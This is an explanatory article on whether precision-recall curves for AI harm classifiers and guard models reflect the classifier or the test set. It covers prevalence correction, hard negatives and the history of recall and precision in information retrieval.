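# Do precision-recall curves for AI harm classifiers measure the classifier or the test set?

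## What a precision-recall curve shows and what the question asks

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text (a prompt, a chatbot's response, or the two together) is to be harmful under some policy. Companies use these classifiers to block dangerous requests to their chatbots and dangerous answers from them. To evaluate a classifier, researchers run it on a test set, a collection of items already labelled harmful or benign, and often draw a precision-recall curve from the results. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Flagging more items usually raises recall and lowers precision. The curve shows this trade-off, with one point for each score an operator could set as the cut-off for flagging.

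The same classifier can have very different precision-recall curves on different test sets. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) computed the area under the curve, a score from 0 to 1, for thirteen guard models, which are harm classifiers built from language models. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.95 on the SafeRLHF test set and 0.56 on ToxicChat. Part of that gap comes from a difference in task, because SafeRLHF tests how well a model judges responses and ToxicChat tests how well it judges prompts. But the same model also scored 0.56, 0.79 and 0.90 on the three sets that contain only prompts, so it is fair to ask what any one of these figures measures.

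### From a text to a flag

Shieldstral, a small guard model that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is a convenient example because its score is so simple. Each input has three parts: an instruction about context and strictness, a yes/no question that expresses the policy (such as "Does this content promote violence?"), and the content to judge. The model processes all of this once. At the point where its answer would begin, it has a number for every word it could produce next, and Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, keep only the numbers for "yes" and "no". The score is

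$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If the "yes" number is 2 higher, the score is 0.88, and if the "no" number is 2 higher, it is 0.12. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says operators can set a threshold on the score or rank items by it.

Other guard models write only "safe" or "unsafe", so the evaluator has to derive a score. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study of a guard model for Taiwan, used the probability that the model gave to its first word. The score was that probability if the word was "unsafe" and one minus that probability if it was "safe".

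The threshold is the score at or above which the system flags an item. Calvi and colleagues set it at 0.5. Every item is then one of four types. At or above the threshold, a harmful item is a true positive (TP) and a benign one is a false positive (FP). Below it, a harmful item is a false negative (FN) and a benign one is a true negative (TN). The basic measures are all ratios of the counts of these four types.

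| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged items that are harmful |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful items that the classifier flags |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of benign items that the classifier flags |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all items | share of all items that are harmful |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all items | share of all items that the classifier flags |

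Recall is calculated only from harmful items, and the false-positive rate only from benign ones. Precision's denominator counts flagged items of both kinds, so precision changes with the proportion of harmful items in the test set, even if the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

### Ten prompts in order

Suppose a classifier scores ten prompts under a policy against helping people to threaten, cheat or spy on others. A real test would need far more prompts, but ten make the arithmetic easy to follow. Four of the prompts are harmful, so the prevalence is 0.40. In each row, the last three columns give the measures for a threshold set at that row's score, which flags that prompt and every prompt above it.

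| Rank | Prompt | Score | Label | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a threat that will make my ex drop the charges | 0.96 | harmful | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | How do I kill a process that ignores Ctrl-C? | 0.91 | benign | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | How can I read my flatmate's email without her knowing? | 0.83 | harmful | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Draft a letter from a bank that gets people to send card numbers | 0.74 | harmful | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
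| 5 | Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 0.58 | benign | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 6 | Summarise the plot of a heist film | 0.37 | benign | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Gran forgets things now. How do I get her to sign the house over? | 0.29 | harmful | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | What does a locksmith charge at night? | 0.15 | benign | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 9 | Translate this menu into French | 0.06 | benign | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
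| 10 | Suggest a name for a grey cat | 0.02 | benign | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the system flags the top five prompts. Three of those five are harmful, so precision is 3/5. There are four harmful prompts in total, so recall is 3/4. The other two flagged prompts are among the six benign ones, so the false-positive rate is 2/6. The recall and false-positive rate at a given threshold make up an operating point.

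Plotting precision against recall for all ten rows gives the precision-recall curve. It starts at a precision of 1, falls to 0.50 when the programmer's question about killing a process is flagged, rises to 0.75 over the next two prompts, and then falls towards 0.40. (A threshold above 0.96 flags nothing, so precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.) Sameni (2025) shows in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* that the curve always ends at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. The lowest threshold flags the whole test set, so precision there is the share of harmful items in the set, which is the prevalence.

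The ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", from signal detection) plots recall against the false-positive rate. At each row down the table, the curve moves up by a quarter if the prompt is harmful and right by a sixth if it is benign, so it never drops. It ends at the top right corner whatever the prevalence. *Resolving power* (2023) recounts a 2006 demonstration by Davis and Goadrich that, on any single test set, the points on the ROC and precision-recall curves correspond one to one.

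Both curves depend only on the order of the items. Halving every score in the table would change neither curve, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing. A good curve therefore means that a good threshold exists, but someone still has to find it. The results of Lek and colleagues show a milder form of this problem in real guard models. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 4B had the largest precision-recall area of all thirteen models, 0.91, but its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at the fixed threshold of 0.5 was only 0.69. LLaDA-Guard had a smaller area, 0.85, but a better F1, 0.78.

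Researchers often summarize each curve by the area under it, called AUPRC for precision-recall and AUROC for ROC. One way to compute AUPRC is average precision, which averages the precision at each rank where a harmful item appears. For the ten prompts in the table, this is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4, or 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked harmful item scores higher than a randomly picked benign one. In the table, 19 of the 24 possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.79. A classifier that scores at random has an AUROC of about 0.5 on any large test set, but its AUPRC, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, equals the share of positives. An AUPRC of 0.40 would therefore be no better than random scoring on a large set with the same prevalence as these ten prompts, but a strong result on one where 1% of items are harmful.

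### The older version of the problem

Precision and recall come from information retrieval, the field behind library catalogues and search engines, which has used them for some sixty years. A user puts a query to a collection, the system ranks the documents, and judges decide which of them are relevant to the query. Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, traces this way of testing to the Cranfield experiments, which Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of an English aeronautics college, led from 1958 to 1966. Cleverdon's first project directly compared four rival indexing schemes, at a time when people mostly argued about such schemes on philosophical grounds. The second project added relevance judgements, which made it possible to measure precision as well as recall. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* gives the standard vocabulary, which applies to harm classifiers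 almost word for word.

| Information retrieval | Harm classification |
|---|---|
| collection | test set |
| document | prompt, response or exchange |
| query | policy |
| relevant | harmful |
| relevance judgement | label |
| rank cut-off | threshold |
| fallout | false-positive rate |
| generality | prevalence |

In Shieldstral the translation is literal, with the policy question in an input field named "Query" and the content in one named "Document".

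There is one real difference. Retrieval researchers draw a curve for each query and then average over many queries, so that no single request decides the result. A harm classifier's test usually has one policy and therefore one curve. (Calvi and colleagues come closer to the older practice in one of their tests, which puts 90 different policy questions to the model.)

Safety papers also use the word "query" in nearly the opposite sense. In *PGuard* (2026), "query classification" means deciding whether a user's prompt is harmful, and the "benign multimodal queries" in *Omni-UBench* (2026) are likewise items for the classifier to judge. A "test query" in a safety benchmark is thus one of the items being ranked, whereas in retrieval it is the request the items are ranked for. The difference matters when someone applies a result from one field to the other, because harder queries in a retrieval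 test change only the requests, while harder queries in a safety benchmark change the collection itself.

### What fixes a curve

Five things completely determine a measured curve: the scores of the harmful items, the scores of the benign items, the prevalence, the labels, and the scoring rule, which is the procedure that turns a ranked list into points, a line and an area. They are not independent, because changing one label moves an item from one group of scores to the other and so changes the prevalence.

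Sameni's algebra shows how the first three combine. The ROC curve depends only on the distributions of scores among harmful items and among benign items. The precision-recall curve also depends on prevalence. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) shows that recall, false-positive rate and prevalence are enough to give the share of all items in each of the four outcomes at a given threshold. The ROC curve plots only the first two.

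The classifier supplies only the scores used to draw a precision-recall curve. The people who assembled the test set determined the prevalence, and the annotators determined the labels. The evaluation code sets the scoring rule. Chu and colleagues, for instance, join the points with straight lines, while average precision uses steps.

The scores on the curve also depend on the test set, because a classifier will score any text and the curve includes only the texts that somebody chose. Removing the question about killing a process from the ten prompts leaves the classifier and the other nine scores unchanged, but the three highest-scoring prompts are now all harmful, average precision rises from 0.75 to 0.92, and AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.90. The removed prompt is a hard negative, a benign item that resembles a harmful one. Confusing it with a threat is the classifier's mistake, but whoever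 builds the test set decides how many hard negatives to include, if any.

### Two simple answers

One answer is that a precision-recall curve measures the classifier. People in information retrieval wanted a measure of the system itself from early on. In 1967 John Swets, who came to the field from signal detection, asked for a measure of only how well a system separates the items a user wants from the rest. According to Van Rijsbergen, Swets chose not to use the precision-recall curve for this purpose and based the measure on recall and fallout instead.

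Chu and colleagues also treat the area under the precision-recall curve as a property of the model. Their fine-tuned guard raised the area from 0.654 to 0.970, which they read as a gain in "intrinsic discriminative ability, independent of threshold selection". The area is independent of the threshold because it covers every threshold, but it can still depend heavily on the test set. Their test set had 20% harmful prompts, compared with 7.18% in the pool it was drawn from, and the training prompts came from the same pool. The fine-tuned guard and the baseline were tested on the same prompts, so the gain is real on prompts of that kind. F1 rose by 0.289 on the Taiwanese prompts but by only 0.107 on ToxicChat, which comes from a different source.

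If a precision-recall curve depended only on the classifier, readers could compare AUPRCs from different papers, and an operator could read off the precision to expect in a product. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that published figures help organisations set thresholds and decide when to bring in human review. The model card, which covers OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse, reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected, but they add the condition "If the test set is true to life". They would not need this condition if the results depended only on the classifier.

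The results of Lek and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the view that a precision-recall curve measures only the test set. On ToxicChat alone, the AUPRC of their thirteen models ranges from 0.54 to 0.91. Every model was tested on the same items and labels, so the spread comes from differences in the models' scores. A reader who thought the curve measured only the test set would treat a published curve as a description of a benchmark, of no use for predicting what happens in a product and of little use for choosing between classifiers.

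The same results also show that how far a change of test set moves the curve depends on the classifier. Across the three prompt sets, Llama Guard 4 ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, while Qwen3Guard 4B stayed between 0.86 and 0.98. The curve therefore can't be divided into a fixed contribution from the classifier and a remainder from the test set.

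## How the share of harmful items in the test set moves the curve

Prevalence is the easiest influence on a precision-recall curve to isolate, because its effect on precision follows from the definitions. Take a test set of $N$ items, of which a share $\pi$ are harmful. A classifier with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$ flags $\pi R N$ harmful items and $(1-\pi) F N$ benign ones. Precision is the harmful part of that total, and $N$ cancels:

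$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. On a million items, those two rates give these results:

| Prevalence | Harmful items | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 0.48 |
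| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.009 |

The classifier is the same in every row. From the top row to the bottom, the number of benign items it flags only doubles, while the number of harmful items it flags falls by a factor of 5,000 because the test set contains so few of them. A reviewer would find harm in almost all of the flagged items at 50% prevalence, but in about one of every 112 at 0.01%.

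Writing the same formula in odds makes the pattern easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

The left side is the number of harmful items flagged for each benign item flagged. On the right, $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is the number of harmful items in the test set for each benign one, and $R/F$ is 90 for this classifier. Cutting the prevalence tenfold cuts precision almost tenfold when harmful items are very rare, but precision barely changes when they are common because it is already close to 1. Someone who had only seen results from test sets with 10% to 50% harmful items could easily conclude that prevalence matters little.

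The odds also give a rough test of whether a false-positive rate is low enough. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) describes a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01, applied to data with one positive item (one it should find) for every hundred negatives. Half of its alarms are false. The classifier in the table would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0001, a hundred times lower than its current rate, to reach a precision of 0.9 at a prevalence of 0.1% with the same recall.

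Retrieval researchers had this formula in the 1960s. Robertson (2007), in *On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness*, cites a 1966 report by Cleverdon and colleagues for it, and Van Rijsbergen's *Evaluation* gives it with generality in place of prevalence and fallout in place of the false-positive rate. This mattered in practice because researchers normally tested a system on a small part of a large document file and extrapolated to the whole. Salton (1972), in *The “generality” effect and the retrieval evaluation for large collections*, pointed out that the accuracy of the extrapolation depends on the generality of the collections, and compared several collections of different size and generality in documentation and aerodynamics. By the formula, if recall and fallout are the same in both, a test collection with a larger share of relevant documents than the full file overstates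 the precision on the full file.

Some researchers wanted to drop precision for this kind of work. In 1969, *The Parametric Description of Retrieval Tests* argued that fallout was more useful than precision as a measure to report with recall. Egghe (2004), in *A universal method of information retrieval evaluation*, still objected that the usual measures depend on generality and so can't support universal comparisons. Egghe proposed also reporting the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant.

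### From one point to the whole curve

A precision-recall curve is a series of operating points. When prevalence changes, the formula gives each point a new precision but recall stays the same, so the points move straight up or down. Points with a false-positive rate close to zero hardly move, while the right-hand end of the curve moves to the new prevalence.

Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked this on a simple artificial problem. Williams trained a classifier and drew its curve on a test set of 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used the formula to predict the curve for one positive to every ten negatives. A second test set, with 500 positives and 5,000 negatives, produced a curve very close to the prediction. Williams attributes the small differences to the smaller number of positives. The result is simple algebra, but Williams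 thought it was not well known, and mentions a 2006 introduction to ROC analysis that shows curves for both ratios without commenting on how they are related.

Williams argues that the ratio of harmful to harmless items in the training data, by contrast, should not affect the test curves of a classifier that outputs probabilities. In the ideal case, changing the training ratio adds the same constant to every item's log odds, which shifts the threshold but does not change the order of the items.

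*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) draws two precision-recall curves from a single ROC curve, for class ratios of 1:10 and 1:100. It concludes that a precision-recall curve has little value without a stated class ratio. To show the effect directly, it suggests plotting the precision of one operating point against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic scale. Its hypothetical example has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. By the formula, the precision at that point is 0.86 at a prevalence of 1%, 0.38 at 0.1% and 0.06 at 0.01%.

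The table shows how the area under the precision-recall curve for the previous section's ten prompts changes with prevalence. The recall and false-positive rate at the ranks of the four harmful prompts stay at their measured values.

| Prevalence | Rank 1 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 7 | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (as tested) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
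| 4% | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

The precision of 1 in the rank 1 column is unreliable. None of the six benign prompts scored above the top harmful one, so the measured false-positive rate is zero, which gives a precision of 1 at any prevalence. Six prompts can't show that the true rate is zero. It could easily be several per cent, in which case precision at 0.4% prevalence would be tiny. Yet this precision of 1 accounts for 0.25 of the 0.26 in the bottom row.

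Real detectors show the same drop. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors meant to flag AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One of them, LR-C, has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is only 0.076 if 2% of cases are attacks, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of cases are attacks, the formula gives a precision of 0.0040. These figures imply that $R/F$ is about 4, compared with 90 for the classifier in the first table.

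### Chance and the worst possible ranking

The formula also shows why the area under a random classifier's curve equals the prevalence. A random classifier flags the same share of harmful and benign items, so $R = F$, and the two cancel to leave a precision of $\pi$ at every threshold. Its curve is therefore a horizontal line at height $\pi$, which changes with the prevalence.

Even the worst possible classifier scores above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) showed in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* that no classifier, however bad, can reach certain parts of the plot. In their example of 100 positives and 200 negatives, a recall of 0.6 means 60 true positives. A precision of 0.2 would then require 240 false positives, which is impossible with only 200 negatives.

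The lowest possible curve comes from a ranking that puts every benign item above every harmful one. By the time the threshold reaches the first harmful item, the system has already flagged all the benign ones, so $F = 1$. Putting that into the formula gives the minimum precision at each recall, and integrating over recall gives the minimum area:

$$\text{AUPRC}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

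| Prevalence | Worst possible ranking | Random ranking | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 |

On a balanced test set, a classifier that ranks every harmless item above every harmful one still gets an AUPRC of 0.31. Boyd and colleagues describe two tasks on a film database: predicting people's gender, where about half of the candidate answers are true, and predicting genre, where about 5% are. An area of 0.4 is worse than guessing on the gender task but reasonably good on the genre task. Averaging the areas from the two tasks treats a 0.4 on either as equally good. Averaging a harm classifier's AUPRC over benchmarks with different shares of harmful items has the same problem.

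Their proposed correction is a normalised area, which subtracts the minimum and rescales so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\text{normalised area} = \frac{\text{AUPRC} - \text{AUPRC}_{\min}}{1 - \text{AUPRC}_{\min}}$$

This keeps the order of classifiers on any one test set but removes only part of the effect of prevalence. A random ranking still gets 0.28 on a balanced set and 0.005 on a set with 1% harmful items. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge this, and their experiment shows how much of the effect remains. They trained models to predict who advises whom in a university department, using data that originally had 24 negatives for every positive. They tested each model on the original test set and on one with enough negatives removed to match the model's training ratio.

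| Training ratio | Area, test set at the training ratio | Area, original test set (1:24) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.851 | 0.330 |
| 1:3 | 0.678 | 0.343 |
| 1:10 | 0.383 | 0.258 |
| 1:24 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

The model trained on balanced data scores 0.851 on a balanced test set and 0.330 on the original one. Normalising the areas changes these to 0.785 and 0.316, so the gap is nearly as large as before. On the original test set, this model is slightly worse than the one trained at 1:24. The middle column could therefore mislead anyone choosing a training method, because it seems to show that balanced training data more than doubles performance, from 0.363 to 0.851.

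### Recomputing precision at a stated prevalence

A more thorough fix is to put the prevalence of interest into the precision formula. Brabec and colleagues recommend this as the normal way to evaluate a classifier. Evaluators would estimate recall and the false-positive rate as accurately as possible, on a test set with whatever class ratio serves that purpose, and then compute precision for each ratio that matters.

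Brabec and Machlica do the calculation by reweighting the counts. If the test set's prevalence is $\pi$ and the prevalence of interest is $\pi_0$, each true positive counts as $\pi_0/\pi$ and each false positive as $(1-\pi_0)/(1-\pi)$. Suppose a balanced test set of 1,000 prompts gives 450 true positives and 5 false positives, for a precision of 0.99. To estimate precision at 1% prevalence, each true positive counts as 0.02 and each false positive as 1.98, so the totals become 9 and 9.9. Precision is then 9/18.9, or 0.48, which matches the first table.

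Readers can convert a published precision to a different prevalence themselves, as long as the paper states the prevalence in its test set. *Improved pathogenicity prediction for rare human missense variants*, a genetics paper about telling disease-causing mutations from harmless ones, converts the precision on each test set to the precision expected at a prevalence of 50%, using only the original precision and prevalence. The conversion expresses precision as odds and multiplies it by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. For example, 20% of the prompts in Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese test set were harmful, compared with 7.18% in the pool it was drawn from, so the ratio is about 0.31. A precision of 0.90 on that test set is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by the ratio gives about 2.8 to 1, or a precision of 0.74 at the pool's prevalence.

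Researchers in other fields have arrived at the same calculation. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) examined which kinds of object were hard for a computer-vision system to detect. The test images contained 4,528 people and 244 cows. With so many people to find, a detector for people could make many more false detections than a detector for cows and still have the same precision. The paper's normalised precision replaces the actual number of objects in each category with a single constant, about 743. For one detector, this lowered average precision for people from 0.410 to 0.214 and raised it for cows from 0.214 to 0.311, so people ranked as harder to detect than cows instead of easier.

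The same problem affects results broken down by type of harm. Suppose a classifier scores violence and self-harm separately, and the test set has 500 violent prompts, 50 self-harm prompts and 1,000 benign ones. If the classifier has a recall of 0.9 for each type of harm and wrongly flags 1% of the benign prompts for each, its precision is 0.98 for violence and 0.82 for self-harm. The classifier is equally good at detecting both, and its precision differs only because the test set has more violent prompts than self-harm prompts.

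Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, were interested in fraud detection, where the share of fraudulent transactions can change by a factor of ten from one day to the next. They show a system whose AUPRC fell over a period in which the share of fraud was also falling, so the area alone could not reveal whether the detector had become worse. Their calibrated precision is

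$$\text{precision}_c = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + w\,\text{FP}}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference prevalence, so that $w$ is the prevalence odds in the test set divided by the reference odds. Dividing Brabec and Machlica's reweighted counts by the weight on the true positives gives exactly this expression, so it is the same correction under another name. In a simulation in which prevalence fell from 50% to 0.1%, the ordinary areas changed a great deal and the calibrated ones stayed almost level. Siblini and colleagues suggest writing the reference prevalence into contracts, so that a supplier can guarantee a level of performance without also guaranteeing how many criminals will turn up.

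Someone still has to choose the reference prevalence, and that choice can decide which classifier looks best. Suppose classifier A has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and classifier B has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. At a reference prevalence of 50%, A has the higher F1 score (0.92 versus 0.75), but at 1%, B does (0.71 versus 0.26). The ranking by area under the precision-recall curve can also reverse, as Brabec and colleagues show with a pair of crossing ROC curves.

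The convenient choice of 50% is therefore a bad one for rare harms. Siblini and colleagues ranked models on more than 600 public datasets with several measures. On the four datasets where under 1% of items were positive, precision-recall areas calibrated to 50% agreed more with the ROC area than with the ordinary precision-recall area. Their advice is to keep the reference close to the real prevalence unless there is a specific reason to change it. (One related measure, precision gain, needs no reference, because as Williams shows it depends only on $F/R$.)

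### How many benign items the calculation needs

Precision recomputed for a low prevalence depends heavily on the estimated false-positive rate. In the balanced test of 1,000 prompts above, that estimate rests on five false positives. With four or six, precision on the test set itself would barely change, staying between 0.987 and 0.991, but precision recomputed for a prevalence of 0.1% would range from 0.070 to 0.101.

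Brabec and colleagues prove that the absolute error in precision, at any prevalence, is no greater than the larger of the relative errors in recall and the false-positive rate. In their example, a recall of 0.6 ± 0.06 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 ± 0.0001 are both uncertain by 10%, so precision is within 0.1 of its estimated value. If the uncertainty in the false-positive rate grows to 0.0005, which still looks small, the bound rises to 0.5. The actual worst case is then about 0.31, at a prevalence near 0.15%. Even 10,000 benign items may be too few to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.001 precisely enough, because they would produce only about ten false positives.

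A common alternative is to discard items at random until the test set has the desired prevalence, then measure precision directly. This estimates the same quantity with less data. Siblini and colleagues tried it on credit-card transactions and found that the average over 1,000 random selections agreed with their formula, but a single selection can be well off. Brabec and colleagues tested an image classifier that had to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in a collection where one image in a thousand showed one. To get a curve for a prevalence of one in a hundred, they tried both reweighting the full collection and discarding most of the images without agamas. They repeated the second method 30 times and got noticeably different curves, although each reduced set still had about 5,000 images.

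*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* directly compares discarding attacks with reweighting. An earlier version of the study discarded attacks to reach a prevalence of 2%, which gave an interval for LR-C 2.46 times as wide as the one from reweighting.

### When recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed

All these corrections depend on recall and the false-positive rate staying the same when the mix of harmful and benign items changes. Both stay the same if the harmful items in the new setting are like those in the test set, the benign items are too, and only the proportions differ.

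Randomly removing items from one class meets this condition. If someone removes a random half of the harmful items, about half of those above the threshold and about half of those below it disappear, so recall stays roughly the same. The false-positive rate doesn't change, because the benign items are untouched. The condition also holds when researchers collect the two classes separately, as long as each sample represents its class. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, point out that the analyst in effect chooses the share of positives in such a design, so it carries no information about the share in the population.

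The formula holds only if items are removed at random. In the ten-prompt example, removing the benign question about killing a process raised average precision from 0.75 to 0.92. It also raised the prevalence from 4 in 10 to 4 in 9, but by the formula, removing a typical benign prompt would have raised average precision only to 0.78. The rest of the increase came from removing the benign prompt that was hardest for the classifier.

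The premise can also fail without anyone editing the test set. When a new trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards spreads online, the share of harmful prompts rises, and many of the new ones are of a kind the classifier has never seen. Prevalence and recall then change together. A stricter policy has a similar effect because it relabels borderline benign items as harmful, which changes the makeup of both classes.

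Robertson calls the corresponding assumption in retrieval a strong one, and adds that it may fail there because a search engine's score for one document may depend on the other documents in the collection. A guard model that judges each prompt by itself avoids this problem. Robertson still thinks precision depends heavily on generality, because any other dependencies are extremely unlikely to cancel out the one in the formula. That seems right for harm classifiers too. Recall might also change in the new setting, which is a reason to measure it again there, but precision would still need to be recalculated for the new prevalence.

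Siblini and colleagues compare ordinary and calibrated precision to diagnose why a fraud classifier's precision has dropped. If ordinary precision falls from one month to the next but calibrated precision stays level, the drop comes from a falling share of fraud, and moving the threshold may be enough. If calibrated precision falls as well, the transactions have changed and the model may need retraining.

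The two papers by Brabec and co-authors seem to conflict. In 2018, Brabec and Machlica wanted test sets to resemble the real data as closely as possible, ideally with no sampling at all. Two years later, Brabec and colleagues argued against matching the real class ratio. The later advice is right about the ratio, because the formula can correct it afterwards. But the 2018 advice still holds for the items within each class, because the formula can't correct for unrepresentative ones.

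The hijacked-agent study measured how much such a mismatch can lower precision. With prevalence held at 2%, LR-C's precision was 0.117 when all the negatives were ordinary benign cases, 0.076 when 27% were hard negatives, and 0.039 when all were hard negatives. Going from the easiest mix to the hardest lowered precision as much as cutting the prevalence from 2% to about 0.6%.

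## Why precision falls as recall rises

A change in prevalence moves a precision-recall curve up or down, but the curve still slopes downwards. Most of that slope comes from arithmetic, although it can look like a fact about the classifier, which seems to raise more false alarms for each extra harmful item it catches. Retrieval researchers also once treated the slope as an empirical law about indexes and searches, and they argued about it for decades.

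### Cleverdon's inverse relationship

In the 1950s, before researchers had measured how precision falls as recall rises, Robert Fairthorne distinguished "All-But-Not-Only" searches, which find every relevant document along with some irrelevant ones, from "Only-But-Not-All" searches, which find only relevant documents but miss some. Cleverdon (1974), in *User Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, recalls that people first thought the two aims might need separate systems. Fairthorne's distinction gradually became the claim that no search can find all the relevant documents and only those.

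Cleverdon (1991), in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, describes the result of a supplementary test in Cranfield 1 as the first experimental sign that recall and precision move in opposite directions. The main test did not measure precision, which Sparck Jones, in *The Cranfield tests*, calls its real limitation. The supplementary test did, using 1,000 metallurgy papers and 104 questions. Cleverdon's team had given each paper an average of twelve index entries, which it cut to eight, then five, then three, repeating the searches each time. According to Sparck Jones, Lancaster and Mills concluded that the inverse relationship between recall and precision was inescapable.

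Don Swanson of the University of Chicago criticized the Cranfield work, mainly for how it obtained its questions. Cleverdon conceded in reply that the simple hypothesis needed changing, and it soon needed further changes because of results from Salton and from Cranfield 2. In Cranfield 2, a search that accepted any document sharing one term with the question had 95.0% recall and 0.9% precision. Requiring four shared terms lowered recall to 38.1% and raised precision to 7.6%.

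Cleverdon (1972), in *On the Inverse Relationship of Recall and Precision*, says critics had "quite rightly attacked" the original claim that recall and precision are inversely related, and restates it with four qualifications. The relationship holds within a single system when the searcher runs a series of sub-searches in order of decreasing expected precision, the requirements are those stated in the question, and the results are averages over many searches.

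The claim is limited to a single system because another system may do better on both measures at once. For example, one guard model can have a higher precision-recall curve than another on the same test set.

The order of the sub-searches matters because someone who began with the least precise one would see precision start low and rise. Precision falls only if the ranking puts the results most likely to be relevant first. Retrieval researchers call the ideal version the probability ranking principle, under which a system ranks documents by their probability of being relevant. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, shows that this is the best policy under certain assumptions, and says the main difficulty is judging each document independently of the rest. Van Rijsbergen, in *Retrieval effectiveness*, says that, given the principle, it is not difficult to prove that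 expected recall and expected precision are inversely related. A real classifier only approximates such a ranking. In a 2011 talk summarised in The Noisy Channel's *CIKM 2011 Industry Event Stephen Robertson on Why Recall Matters* (2011), Robertson pointed out that returning more results can never lower recall, whereas the fall in precision is only a hypothesis about systems designed to follow the principle.

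The qualification about the question answers an objection that Farradane still thought fatal in *The Basis for a Theory of Information Retrieval* (1981). To get a curve from one question, Cleverdon's team dropped search terms one at a time. A search on one term out of four is a much broader question, and many documents answer it, but the team counted only those that answered the original question. Farradane concluded that the curves only demonstrated "the effect of altering the question in relation to a fixed set of answers".

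This objection is weak when the operator of a harm classifier only lowers the threshold, because the policy stays the same. It does apply if the operator changes the policy question. Suppose a Shieldstral user replaces "Does this content promote violence?" with "Does this content mention violence?" but keeps the old labels. The classifier will flag more content, and measured precision will probably fall, even if the classifier judges every item correctly under the new wording.

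Averaging concedes that the curve for a single search can rise in places. The reason for that comes out of the arithmetic.

### Why the curve has to come down

Buckland and Gey (1994), in *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*, start from the share of the collection that a search has retrieved, which in harm classification is the flag rate. Call it $t$. In a test set of $N$ items with prevalence $\pi$, a classifier with recall $R$ has flagged $R\pi N$ harmful items out of $tN$ flagged items in total, so

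$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{t}$$

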